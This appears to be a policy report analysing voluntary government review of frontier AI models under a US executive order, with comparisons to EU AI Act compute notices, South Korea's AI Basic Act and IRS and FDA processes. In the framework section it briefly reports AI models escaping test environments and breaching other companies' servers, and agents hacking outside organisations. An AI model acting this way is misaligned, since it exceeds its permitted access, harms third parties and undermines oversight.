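The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests advanced models for national security risks. It began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In May 2026 CAISI reached similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often hand over versions with reduced safety guardrails, so testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse.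 The new agreements also allow testing in classified settings, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

This kind of access burdens a developer much less than designation under the order might. The developer exposes an unreleased model to outsiders, which is part of k, the cost of asking in the earlier decision rule. But a worrying result does not place the model in a class or start a waiting period, so the developer does not risk d, the cost of designation. In return, it gets tests that can draw on classified knowledge. Many drug and device companies seek the FDA's non-binding advice for much the same reason.

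The three companies that signed in May may also have expected closer scrutiny. On May 4, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, had met technology companies and trade groups the week before to discuss models such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. News of the agreements came within two days. That was too little time to negotiate them, but the companies could have seen in the month since Anthropic's announcement that some kind of review was likely.

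CAISI's tests may since have become less useful to developers as advertising. In June, Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that the center had been told to stop publishing its findings. If the reports are right, developers can no longer point to a public government result when their models do well, but they also face less risk of bad publicity when their models do badly.

### The longer review that Trump dropped

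In May the White House was planning an order with a voluntary framework under which the NSA might run classified tests on models that developers offered, according to Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Trump called off the signing of the draft, which set a 90-day review, after technology executives had gathered at the White House for it, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*. Officials then fought for weeks over how restrictive and mandatory the programme should be, and the final order cut the review to 30 days.

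A draft required nothing of developers, so the episode is better evidence about costs than about how developers behave. Suppose that each day of delay costs a developer $1 million, that government action against a released model would cost it $200 million (the figure for F used earlier), and that coming forward removes this risk. Ignoring the smaller terms, a developer that is sure its model is covered does better to come forward under a 30-day wait if it thinks the chance of government action is above 15%. Under a 90-day wait, that threshold rises to 45%. In this example, the shorter wait makes coming forward worthwhile even for developers that see only a modest risk in staying silent.

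In practice a developer would lose fewer days, because it can run its own final tests at the same time as the government's. The lost days matter most to a company whose rivals are about to release something similar.

### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The directive barred foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Adam Schiff's office. The department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which officials later described as a narrow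 jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards.

*Complaint* (2026), filed by the non-profit Protect Democracy in its suit for records about the programme, alleges that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and that the government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model. The department and the company then negotiated in private for 18 days. On June 26 Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited set of trusted partners that government agencies had designated. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and both models were available again on July 1.

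In this case Anthropic obeyed an order, rather than asking for a classification or yielding to a request. The executive order gives the NSA no call-in power, but the Commerce Department had shown that it could achieve much the same thing with a different law. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, wrote the next day that export restrictions had not been shaping AI companies' decisions. After June 12 they presumably did, so other developers had reason to raise their estimates of q, the chance that the government acts against a released model.

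The same commentary noted that Anthropic had talked to the administration many times about cyber risks and its safeguards. Anthropic had also held back Mythos Preview in April and had a testing agreement from 2024, but none of this protected it. If engaging openly does not reduce a developer's risk of losing F, the developer has little reason to draw attention to a powerful model.

Two facts limit this inference. Officials had no framework in June, so Anthropic could not have obtained a formal answer about either model, and the episode can't show whether such an answer would have protected it. The government was also already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and the Center for American Progress cites "bad blood" with the company as a reason to distrust the administration's motives. If that dispute influenced the decision, q is higher for Anthropic than for its competitors,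 and the competitors learned less from the episode than it seems.

F would be hard to recover in court, even though there are serious doubts about whether export controls cover AI models at all. The Ralls wind farm case took almost two years to produce a ruling on procedure. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, so a victory after two years would concern a model that few customers still wanted. F is probably even larger for the two leading developers that are reportedly preparing to go public, because investors would see a sudden ban as a risk to the whole business.

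### OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI, by contrast, changed its plans without being ordered to. In late June the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked it to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of approved partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

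OpenAI had already previewed GPT-5.6's capabilities for officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also discussed the model on June 24 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. OpenAI began the limited launch on June 26. The administration approved a wider one on July 8, and OpenAI released the model generally the next day.

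OpenAI gave the government access and then agreed to a requested restriction, but was open about its reluctance. Altman publicly called the restriction "bad news" and told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis from a risk intelligence company, quotes OpenAI as not believing that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

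Accounts differ on why OpenAI complied. The Center for American Progress argues that the company had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, and that every request of this kind now carries an implicit threat of export controls. But the source who spoke to Axios said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the controls. Both accounts can be true if they explain different decisions. OpenAI was willing to show officials the model before the controls, so the threat isn't needed to explain that decision. The threat is the likelier explanation for its later willingness to delay a launch, though nobody outside the company can confirm this.

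The two companies' losses are only roughly comparable. Most customers waited 13 days for GPT-5.6, while Anthropic's customers went without Fable 5 for about 18. The bigger difference is that Anthropic's customers lost a product they were already using, with ninety minutes' notice, while OpenAI's were waiting for a new one. OpenAI could also serve some customers during the wait. This evidence suggests that going along with a request harms a developer less than being subject to an order, but one case of each is too few to estimate how much less.

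Officials had also, in effect, classified GPT-5.6 without a request from its developer. The source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. The executive order's benchmark was not due until August 1, so officials were probably comparing GPT-5.6 with a model they already knew. A developer could not appeal such a judgement or know exactly what it meant. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had an opaque, "almost vibes-based system" for approving models.

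Google was the next developer to give the government access before release, with its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. It announced this on July 21, as Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Forlini does not mention a request to delay the release. Google would have had little doubt that officials would be interested, since the model was built for cyber work.

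### The framework as reported

The White House said on August 3 that it had met its deadline for the voluntary framework. The government's index of withheld records lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and sent back edits in late July, according to Fortune (2026). On August 4 officials went through the final text with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies.

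The White House did not let attendees scan or photograph the document. According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, participating companies were essentially relying on memory. This may explain why accounts of the text contain little detail and why participants remained unsure about basic points, including how to engage the government and who reviews the models.

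The framework also does not define its two main criteria, state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they were making one. That may be good enough for OpenAI or Anthropic, which don't need the NSA to tell them when they have built one of the strongest models in the world.

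But the vagueness means that few developers are likely to use the determination step. A leading developer can guess whether its model is covered and gains little from a formal answer. A developer slightly behind the frontier is less sure, but it is also less likely to have taken part in the discussions and may not know whom to ask. The framework seems to serve these middling firms worst, although under the decision rule they have the most to learn from an answer, because their p (their own estimate of the chance that their model is covered) is somewhere near a half.

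Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reported that officials encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible. A nearly finished model will not change much after the government tests it, but waiting until then removes most of the planning value of asking whether a model is covered. A developer that learns in March that its June model is covered can schedule its tests and launch around the review, while one that learns a few days before launch can only wait. The executive order still allows developers to ask about models under development, but the reported advice discourages them from doing so.

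A government review in the last 30 days before launch would also come too late to catch a model that does harm while its developer is still testing it. In July, OpenAI models in internal tests broke out of their test environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breaches by their models. The final text had no process for reporting such incidents publicly.

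The reported limits on staff access could matter more to developers than any of this. Axios reported that during the review "employees would be limited from accessing models", which would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Axios doesn't say whose employees, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes them to be the developer's own. AI companies use their newest models to write code and do research, so a company that could not use its best model for a month would lose far more than a month of sales, and d would rise steeply.

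If the sentence refers to government employees, it has the opposite effect. With fewer officials handling the model, theft or leaks would be less likely, so giving access would be less risky for the developer. The executive order calls for rules on insider risk, which would normally apply to whoever receives the model, so this second reading seems at least as likely as the first. But a developer outside the briefings would have to guess which one it was agreeing to.

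The UK's AI Security Institute ran cyber tests on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still unclear in October whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A developer with commitments to the UK government would need to know this before it accepted US review.

### Open-weight and smaller developers

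The framework explicitly places no restrictions on open-weight models after release. Their exclusion spares developers the wait and the scrutiny, but Nolan reports that some fear customers will move to closed models that seem to have government approval, and that companies working with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

Developers' complaint about being left out makes sense if review brings some benefit besides legal protection. The order offers no safe harbour, but a bank choosing between two models may still prefer the one officials have tested. That benefit is part of s, the value of any protection or advantage that designation brings. The complaint is indirect evidence that some developers think s is above zero. They may also dislike being absent when larger rivals talk to the White House, and the two motives are hard to tell apart from outside.

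The exclusion is also awkward for the government, because Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish open-weight models that are close to the American frontier and among those that worry Washington most. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference on August 27 that "we want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency can download open-weight models without permission, so it needs cooperation mainly from closed developers. Kosiba said it was holding extensive discussions with leading ones but did not name them.

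### The dispute over secrecy

The White House does not plan to publish the framework, so companies that didn't attend the August briefings have to decide whether to take part without having seen the terms. Semafor called this a complicated choice. Under the decision rule it is nearly impossible, because these companies cannot estimate k, d or s, and their safest course is to stay out.

In September more than 25 organisations from the political left and right wrote to the White House asking it to release the text of its AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that showing the framework only to the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers, and could let big companies capture the regulator. Stan (2026), in *The rules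 for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, makes a similar point about the advantage to established companies.

The letter argues about what secrecy might do, but it offers no evidence that the large developers asked for secrecy or have profited from it. Those developers also left the August meeting without a copy. But they had seen a draft and sent edits, and a company that helped shape the rules can plan around them better than one that has read about them in the press.

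On August 7, Protect Democracy requested the framework and related records from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, and it sued on September 1. It asked for the procedure, the terms, the participants and the method of choosing trusted partners, information that the IRS and the FDA publish about their own processes. It said it did not want the classified benchmark or the coverage threshold.

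In mid-September the group narrowed its request. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which totaled 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite a September agreement with the group. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government withheld the framework itself partly under the exemption for records classified in the interest of national security, and warned in its letter of "grave damage" from disclosure.

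That is hard to reconcile with what a White House official told Axios in August. The official said the framework would stay private because things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Perhaps officials classified the document later, or perhaps the official was speaking imprecisely. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal.

The index also contains a clue to the scheme's legal basis. Protect Democracy had asked for records identifying it, and the government listed only a May 24 draft of the executive order, which includes a discussion of authorities between the national cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. For a developer, the legal basis directly affects q, because a company that believed officials could not lawfully stop a release could refuse a request more confidently than OpenAI did in June.

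### The September accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft is not listed, although it had signed a testing agreement in May and attended the August briefing.

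The signatories promised to set up robust internal controls, have an independent external auditor check whether those controls work, and have a committee of each company's board evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord's text leaves open the possibility that Congress or regulators will later turn the steps into law.

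Published accounts of the accord contain nothing about classifying models. It applies to companies as a whole, so a signatory doesn't have to say anything about an individual model, and a bad audit does not delay a launch. Companies can choose their own auditors, as far as the reports show. Six chief rivals accepted these terms on the same day, but none has announced a request under the executive order. The most likely reason is that a developer gives up little by signing, since its competitors have made the same promise, and gains goodwill and a say in any later law.

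Joint signing also avoids a problem in Ding's model of safety warnings, where a developer that comes forward alone reveals something about its lead. Because all six companies promised the same internal controls, their promises don't reveal who is ahead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the day of the signing that the technology "has very real risks" and that the mechanism for addressing them was still under discussion. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Competitors have some incentive to report one another's failures, but none of the steps described in the press lets them inspect one another.

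### Whether any developer has asked for a determination

The government's index is the best public evidence of the scheme in use. Its 28 records that name trusted partners concern access to "a covered model" and are dated from June 25 to September 17. The partial return of Mythos 5 and the limited launch of GPT-5.6 both came on June 26, so the earliest records probably concern those two models.

These records suggest that officials were treating at least one model as covered more than a month before the framework was complete. They don't show how the model came to be covered. Its developer might have asked for this, or officials might have decided for themselves, as they seem to have done with GPT-5.6. The index was written in October, so it may apply the framework's terms to emails that didn't use them.

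The later messages are more interesting because they come after August 1, when a developer could in principle have asked for a determination under the finished framework. But the index does not name the companies or the models, and its last entry is from September 17, so it does not cover models released later that autumn.

OpenAI's Astra is an obvious candidate for review because it was the first model to reach the company's own highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. Axios described its release as one of the events that prompted calls for public reporting of incidents, but did not say whether the government had tested it beforehand. OpenAI had classified Astra itself, using its own published scale. Once a company has publicly put its model in the top risk category, the only question it has left for the NSA is whether the agency agrees.

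The lack of a public request is weak evidence that developers avoid asking for classification, because they could ask confidentially, and a developer with a strong unreleased model would not want to announce that it had asked. The public cases are more informative. OpenAI and Google both showed officials a model directly, and in OpenAI's case officials then said what they wanted. A developer that can get an informal view this way from the same officials has no obvious need for a formal one that brings a label and binds nobody. Makers of combination products also mostly ask the FDA informally, even though a binding decision would give them real protection.

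## Classification by notice in the EU and by request in South Korea

The EU's main test is a published threshold, whereas the US order leaves a developer to guess whether its model meets a secret test. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must notify the European Commission once the computing used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The company then takes on extra duties unless it persuades the Commission that the model is an exception. In South Korea, the company first judges its model's classification and can ask a ministry to confirm it.

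### The two-week notice

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. It puts stricter duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the large-scale risks that come with the capabilities of the most advanced models. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

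Article 51 presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission cites an estimate that training at that scale costs tens of millions of euros. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

The second trigger may apply months before a model exists. Companies book computing capacity well in advance, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week notice period begins then. The notice states the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the provider reached it.

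Because the threshold is published, few developers need to ask whether their model is covered. Those with covered models can accept the duties or risk a fine, which since August 2, 2026 can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In a hypothetical example, a provider with €10 billion in turnover faces duties that cost €40 million. If it doesn't notify the Commission and is found out, it could pay a €300 million fine and still have to meet the duties. Notifying has the lower expected cost if the chance of discovery is above about 12%.

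The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has only about 40 people in its safety unit, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. A company with a little-known model just above the threshold might therefore escape notice, though one with a famous model is unlikely to.

### Arguing for an exception

A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue, when it gives notice, that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The European Commission expects actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, size and training data. The provider has to prove its case, and its arguments must manifestly call the presumption of systemic risk into question. The provider cannot rely on safeguards, because the Commission regards a dangerous model with good safeguards as a risk that the provider must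 keep managing.

If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it sends the provider a draft decision and lets it see the file and respond. The provider has much better procedural rights than a developer has under the US order, but Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the provider must meet all the duties while it waits. There is also no default answer, like the FDA's, to give the AI Office a reason to hurry.

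If the Commission accepts a provider's argument, the exemption starts only on the day the Commission notifies the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that its information was seriously incomplete or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision, much as the IRS can revoke a ruling when the facts differ from those the taxpayer gave.

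Developers some way behind the leaders probably have the best chance of an exception. The Act defines the class by comparison with "the most advanced models", which the Commission does not treat as a fixed level. A model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in late 2026 may therefore exceed the threshold and still be far less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, which helps the same developers.

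### Designation without a notice

The Commission also has something like a call-in power, because it can designate a model above the threshold even if the provider fails to notify the Commission of it. The duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, so failing to notify does not legally postpone them, and the provider may also be fined.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It may act after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the number of users, and a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, according to the European Commission. In these cases the duties start only when the provider learns of the decision.

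A provider that disagrees with this second kind of designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, citing reasons that have arisen since the decision. One reason might be that competitors have released more capable models. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again, which is a long time for a company that releases several models a year.

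### What enforcement has shown so far

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to trade secret protection. Press and legal accounts of the first four months of enforcement mention no such list, no designation, no decision on a provider's arguments and no count of notifications. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions when the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, so the Office must have a working list of some kind.

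The lack of reported disputes may mean little, because leading developers have no plausible argument for an exception and models on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A related duty gives a rough idea of how well providers comply. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data, so outsiders can check whether it has. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the Dublin research group AIAL found 39 summaries and judged that another 20 models should have had one. That would put compliance at about two thirds on the day fines became possible. Compliance may be higher for compute notices, which are easier to write and expose the company to fewer copyright claims, but outsiders can't see who failed to send one.

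The first formal requests also suggest that providers benefit from being open with the Commission. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that some providers did not receive the safety questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also reported that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including those that had ignored informal ones. In the decision rule, avoiding a formal request counts as a small positive value of s, the protection a developer gets by coming forward.

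This protection is modest, however. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the Commission as in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic on September 11, the day its spokesman said it could recall models in extreme cases. By October the Commission was investigating both companies over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On December 4 Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that formal proceedings could begin that month.

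Those cases raise the question of when the law starts to apply. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and Uuk notes that the Act generally exempts testing before release. Yet the Commission wants a notice before training begins and treats the model's life as starting with the main training run. A provider could accept the duty to notify and still argue that the other duties do not apply until launch. If that argument succeeds, d (the cost of designation) is lower than it looks, because the provider can put off most of it.

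### How developers can change the count

A published threshold lets companies plan around it. The European Commission therefore set out in detail which computing counts.

| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Producing private synthetic training data, including data the company discards | Producing synthetic data that anyone can access |
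| Training any models whose parameters the company merges into the new one | Training a larger model whose outputs teach the new one |
| Other computing that adds to the model's abilities | Failed experiments and research that only taught the staff something |

The third row matters most. It covers distillation, in which a company trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a company spends 5 × 10²⁵ operations on a large model, 2 × 10²⁴ on generating text with it, and 6 × 10²⁴ on training a small model with that text. The small model's total is 8 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold, though much of its ability comes from the large model. If the company published the text, the small model's total would fall to 6 × 10²⁴.

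The Commission treats all later development by the same provider as part of the original model, and it mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where a model ends. It could therefore argue that a small model distilled from a large one is a version of the large one and belongs in the same class. The guidelines do not settle whether this reading is correct. Under the same principle, further training adds to the total, so a provider cannot restart the compute count with each update.

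Providers also have some leeway in estimating training compute. They may multiply the number of chips by the time the chips ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed used. If 20,000 chips that can each perform 989 trillion operations a second train a model for 12 days, the total is 1.03 × 10²⁵ operations at 50% of peak speed. At 40%, it is 8.2 × 10²⁴ and the provider need not notify. The guidelines accept estimates within 30% of the true figure, and these two totals differ by less than that. Providers must give their best judgement and record their assumptions, so deliberately choosing the lower number would break the rules, but an official would find it hard to prove that the choice was deliberate.

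A developer can also avoid the duties by training less. One that planned to use 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations can stop 10% short and lose very little performance, while one that planned to use 10²⁶ would have to give up nine tenths of its training. The developers most likely to avoid a fixed threshold are therefore those who would land just above it, and their models are probably the least worrying of those it was meant to cover. The Commission can still designate such a model for its capabilities, but it would first have to notice the model.

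The threshold may also change, since the law's preamble, in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, calls for adjusting it as algorithms and hardware improve and for adding benchmarks. Raising it would free developers behind the frontier from classification, and a benchmark would be harder than the threshold to avoid by distillation.

### Changing somebody else's model

A company that modifies another company's model usually has no duties as a provider. Under the guidelines, it becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as exceptional. The company then needs to document only its changes, but if the original model had systemic risk, so does the new version, and the company must send its own notice.

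The relative limit gives odd results for large models. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, another company can use 2 × 10²⁵ to modify it, twice what would trigger a notice for a new model, and remain outside the rules. The Commission chose a relative limit because training on the same amount of extra data takes more computing on a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat small and large models unequally. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure must instead use a third of the general threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk. The guidelines don't explain how to count a series of smaller changes by different companies.

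Developers cannot avoid the Act's rules by publishing a model openly, although they reportedly can under the US framework. The Act relieves some open-source models of paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. A developer outside the EU can avoid the rules by clearly barring use of its model there. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider.

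### How similar arguments fared for online platforms

The Commission has already judged arguments of this kind under the Digital Markets Act, which puts special duties on large online platforms, or "gatekeepers". The law presumes a company is a gatekeeper if it is worth at least €75 billion (or has €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover) and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A company that meets these thresholds must notify the Commission and may argue that it is an exception. The wording closely matches Article 52 of the AI Act, and the test in the AI guidelines, "manifestly calling into question", also resembles the Digital Markets Act.

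ByteDance, which owns TikTok, notified the Commission in July 2023 and argued that it was a challenger to established platforms and that its market value came mostly from China. The Commission designated it that September, and the EU's General Court upheld the decision in July 2024. The court held that ByteDance's worldwide value reflected its financial strength, and noted that TikTok had grown quickly to about half the size of Facebook and Instagram in the EU, despite rival services. It found some errors in the Commission's reasoning, but none that changed the result.

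X, formerly Twitter, notified the Commission in March 2024. The Commission thought X's arguments about the social network were strong enough to justify an investigation, and in October 2024 it decided not to designate X. The platform had enough users, but the Commission concluded that it was not an important gateway for businesses to reach them.

Both companies met the numerical test. X won because its evidence concerned what the law was meant to measure, businesses' dependence on the platform. ByteDance mostly explained why its numbers were high, and its growth counted against its claim that it was only a challenger. Similarly, an AI developer probably won't succeed by arguing that it used its chips inefficiently, unless test results show that the model is weak as a result.

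The Commission also accepted arguments for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser in September 2023, so rebuttals can succeed. But platforms had more reason to try than AI providers do. A gatekeeper has six months after designation to comply, so a platform has no duties while it is under investigation, whereas an AI provider must meet all of its duties while the Commission considers its arguments. By the time the Commission accepts those arguments, the provider might already have paid for the evaluations it wanted to avoid.

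### The code of practice

In the EU, providers that accept they are covered can also sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider that signs and follows the code can use it to show that it meets the Act's duties. Officials then focus on whether the provider is following the code, and may reduce a fine to reflect its commitments. A provider that doesn't sign must show compliance another way and may get more requests for information and access to its models.

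This is much weaker than the safe harbour that CFIUS gives a foreign buyer. The code gives signatories a known way to show compliance and means they face fewer questions, but they can still face an investigation and a fine, and the code does not create a legal presumption that they comply. Only formal technical standards can create that presumption, once European standards bodies write them and the Commission approves them.

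Most of the largest developers signed the code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it had to prove compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, according to PPC Land.

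The companies' choices fit their incentives fairly well. A company that already tests its models for dangerous capabilities gives up little by signing the safety chapter. xAI had more to lose from the copyright commitments, which could help authors and publishers who sue. Meta had published the parameters of its leading models, so it could less easily promise to control them after release. Its stated objection was legal, though, and the two reasons are hard to separate.

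Signing also did not guarantee compliance. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, from a think tank that promotes open access to knowledge, found that three signatories had released new models in the EU without meeting even the reduced standard for training-data summaries. The Commission could not yet fine anyone at that point, so signing carried little risk for the first year. A long list of signatories is therefore weaker evidence of firms' willingness to be regulated than it seems.

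### South Korea's confirmation requests

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, classifies AI mainly by use. The act defines "high-impact" AI as AI that may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in areas it lists, including energy, drinking water, health care, transport, hiring, loan decisions and school assessment. Companies that provide high-impact AI must manage its risks, explain its results as far as technically possible, protect users and keep people in charge of it.

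Article 33 requires a company to review in advance whether its AI is high-impact. A company that is unsure may ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm, and the ministry can consult a committee of experts. The enforcement decree gives the ministry 30 days to answer, and the ministry can extend this once by another 30 days. If the ministry misses the deadline, the company's own classification does not take effect automatically.

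Companies will find this question harder to answer on their own than the EU's, because it requires judgement. An AI system that rejects loan applications is clearly covered, while a chatbot that gives a bank's opening hours is not. A tool that ranks job applicants for a recruiter to review is a less clear case. Companies with products like this have the most to learn from asking the ministry.

Companies have less to fear from misclassifying their own AI in South Korea. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and it applies to failures such as ignoring a corrective order, not to a mistaken self-classification as such. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. Requests for classification will therefore probably lean towards harmless cases, as in the earlier example with a weak threat of enforcement. A company that expects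 to hear that its AI is not high-impact may request a classification so that it can show the answer to a hospital or bank considering its product.

The Act calls the ministry's answer a confirmation but provides no express safe harbour. A company could reasonably cite the answer if the same ministry later questioned its classification. It would be a weaker defence against another regulator, such as the privacy commission, or in a lawsuit by someone the system had harmed. Article 33 also does not require the ministry to publish its answers or the number of requests. Companies therefore cannot rely on having published precedents like the EMA's summaries for cell therapies, and the public will know how many requests are made only if the ministry chooses to report it.

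Korea also uses a computing threshold, but for a separate set of safety duties. The decree sets it at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and adds conditions about how advanced the technology is and how widely it could affect people. A developer whose model falls between the two thresholds would have to notify the European Commission but would have no duties under this part of Korean law. The Article 33 confirmation process covers only whether a system is high-impact, so a developer near the Korean threshold cannot use it to ask whether its model is above or below that threshold.

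## How voluntary model designation would probably perform

The EU and South Korea publish the tests that developers have to apply, so neither is very useful for predicting how developers behave when the test is secret. The older processes are more useful. The table compares eight processes, ending with the scheme under Executive Order 14409.

| Process | Take-up | Confidentiality | Binding effect | Call-in power | Delay |
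|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS letter rulings | At most about 3 per 10,000 business returns | Published without names | Binds the IRS for one taxpayer on the stated facts | Audit, for about 1% of returns | First reply in 21 days |
| IRS advance pricing agreements | 178 applications in 2025 | Confidential | Binds the IRS, and usually a second government, for a term of years | Audit, which the largest companies expect | Median 41.6 months |
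| Dutch tax rulings | 528 requests in 2025 | Shared with other governments; public summary | Binds the Dutch authority, not the European Commission | Audit | 11 months for a pricing agreement |
| CFIUS review | 347 filings in 2025, some compulsory | Covers even the fact of filing | Safe harbour for the deal | Yes, with no time limit | 30 days, or up to 120 for a full notice |
| FDA Pre-Submissions | 4,502 requests in 2025 | Mostly confidential before approval | None | Seldom needed, since review comes later | 70 days |
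| FDA Requests for Designation | 11 decisions in 2024, against 39 informal answers | Some decisions published | Binds the FDA | Seldom needed, since review comes later | 60 days, then the company's own answer stands |
| FDA food ingredient notices | Perhaps 40% of ingredients | Published | None | Yes, but the FDA seldom learns of the ingredient | 180 days, plus up to 90 |
| Covered frontier models | No publicly known request | Unclear for the request itself | None | The NSA can label a model but cannot demand it | No deadline for an answer |

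Most of the take-up figures are counts rather than rates, because nobody knows how many firms were eligible. Firms' use of a process seems to depend less on whether the result is binding than on whether the authority will examine them anyway. Taxpayers rarely request letter rulings, which bind the IRS, while thousands of companies seek FDA advice that binds nobody. Companies also seek pricing agreements despite long delays. The heavily used processes mostly belong to authorities that will eventually examine the firm or can undo what it did. This pattern is rough and comes from a few processes that differ in many other ways.

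The order gives the NSA little power of that kind. The pressure on developers comes mainly from the Commerce Department's export controls, so most of the predictions below depend on how seriously developers take the threat of those controls. The predictions run to the end of 2027 and assume the order stays in force and Congress passes no law on the subject. The percentages are judgements because the data are too limited to calculate them.

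### The largest developers take part, but late

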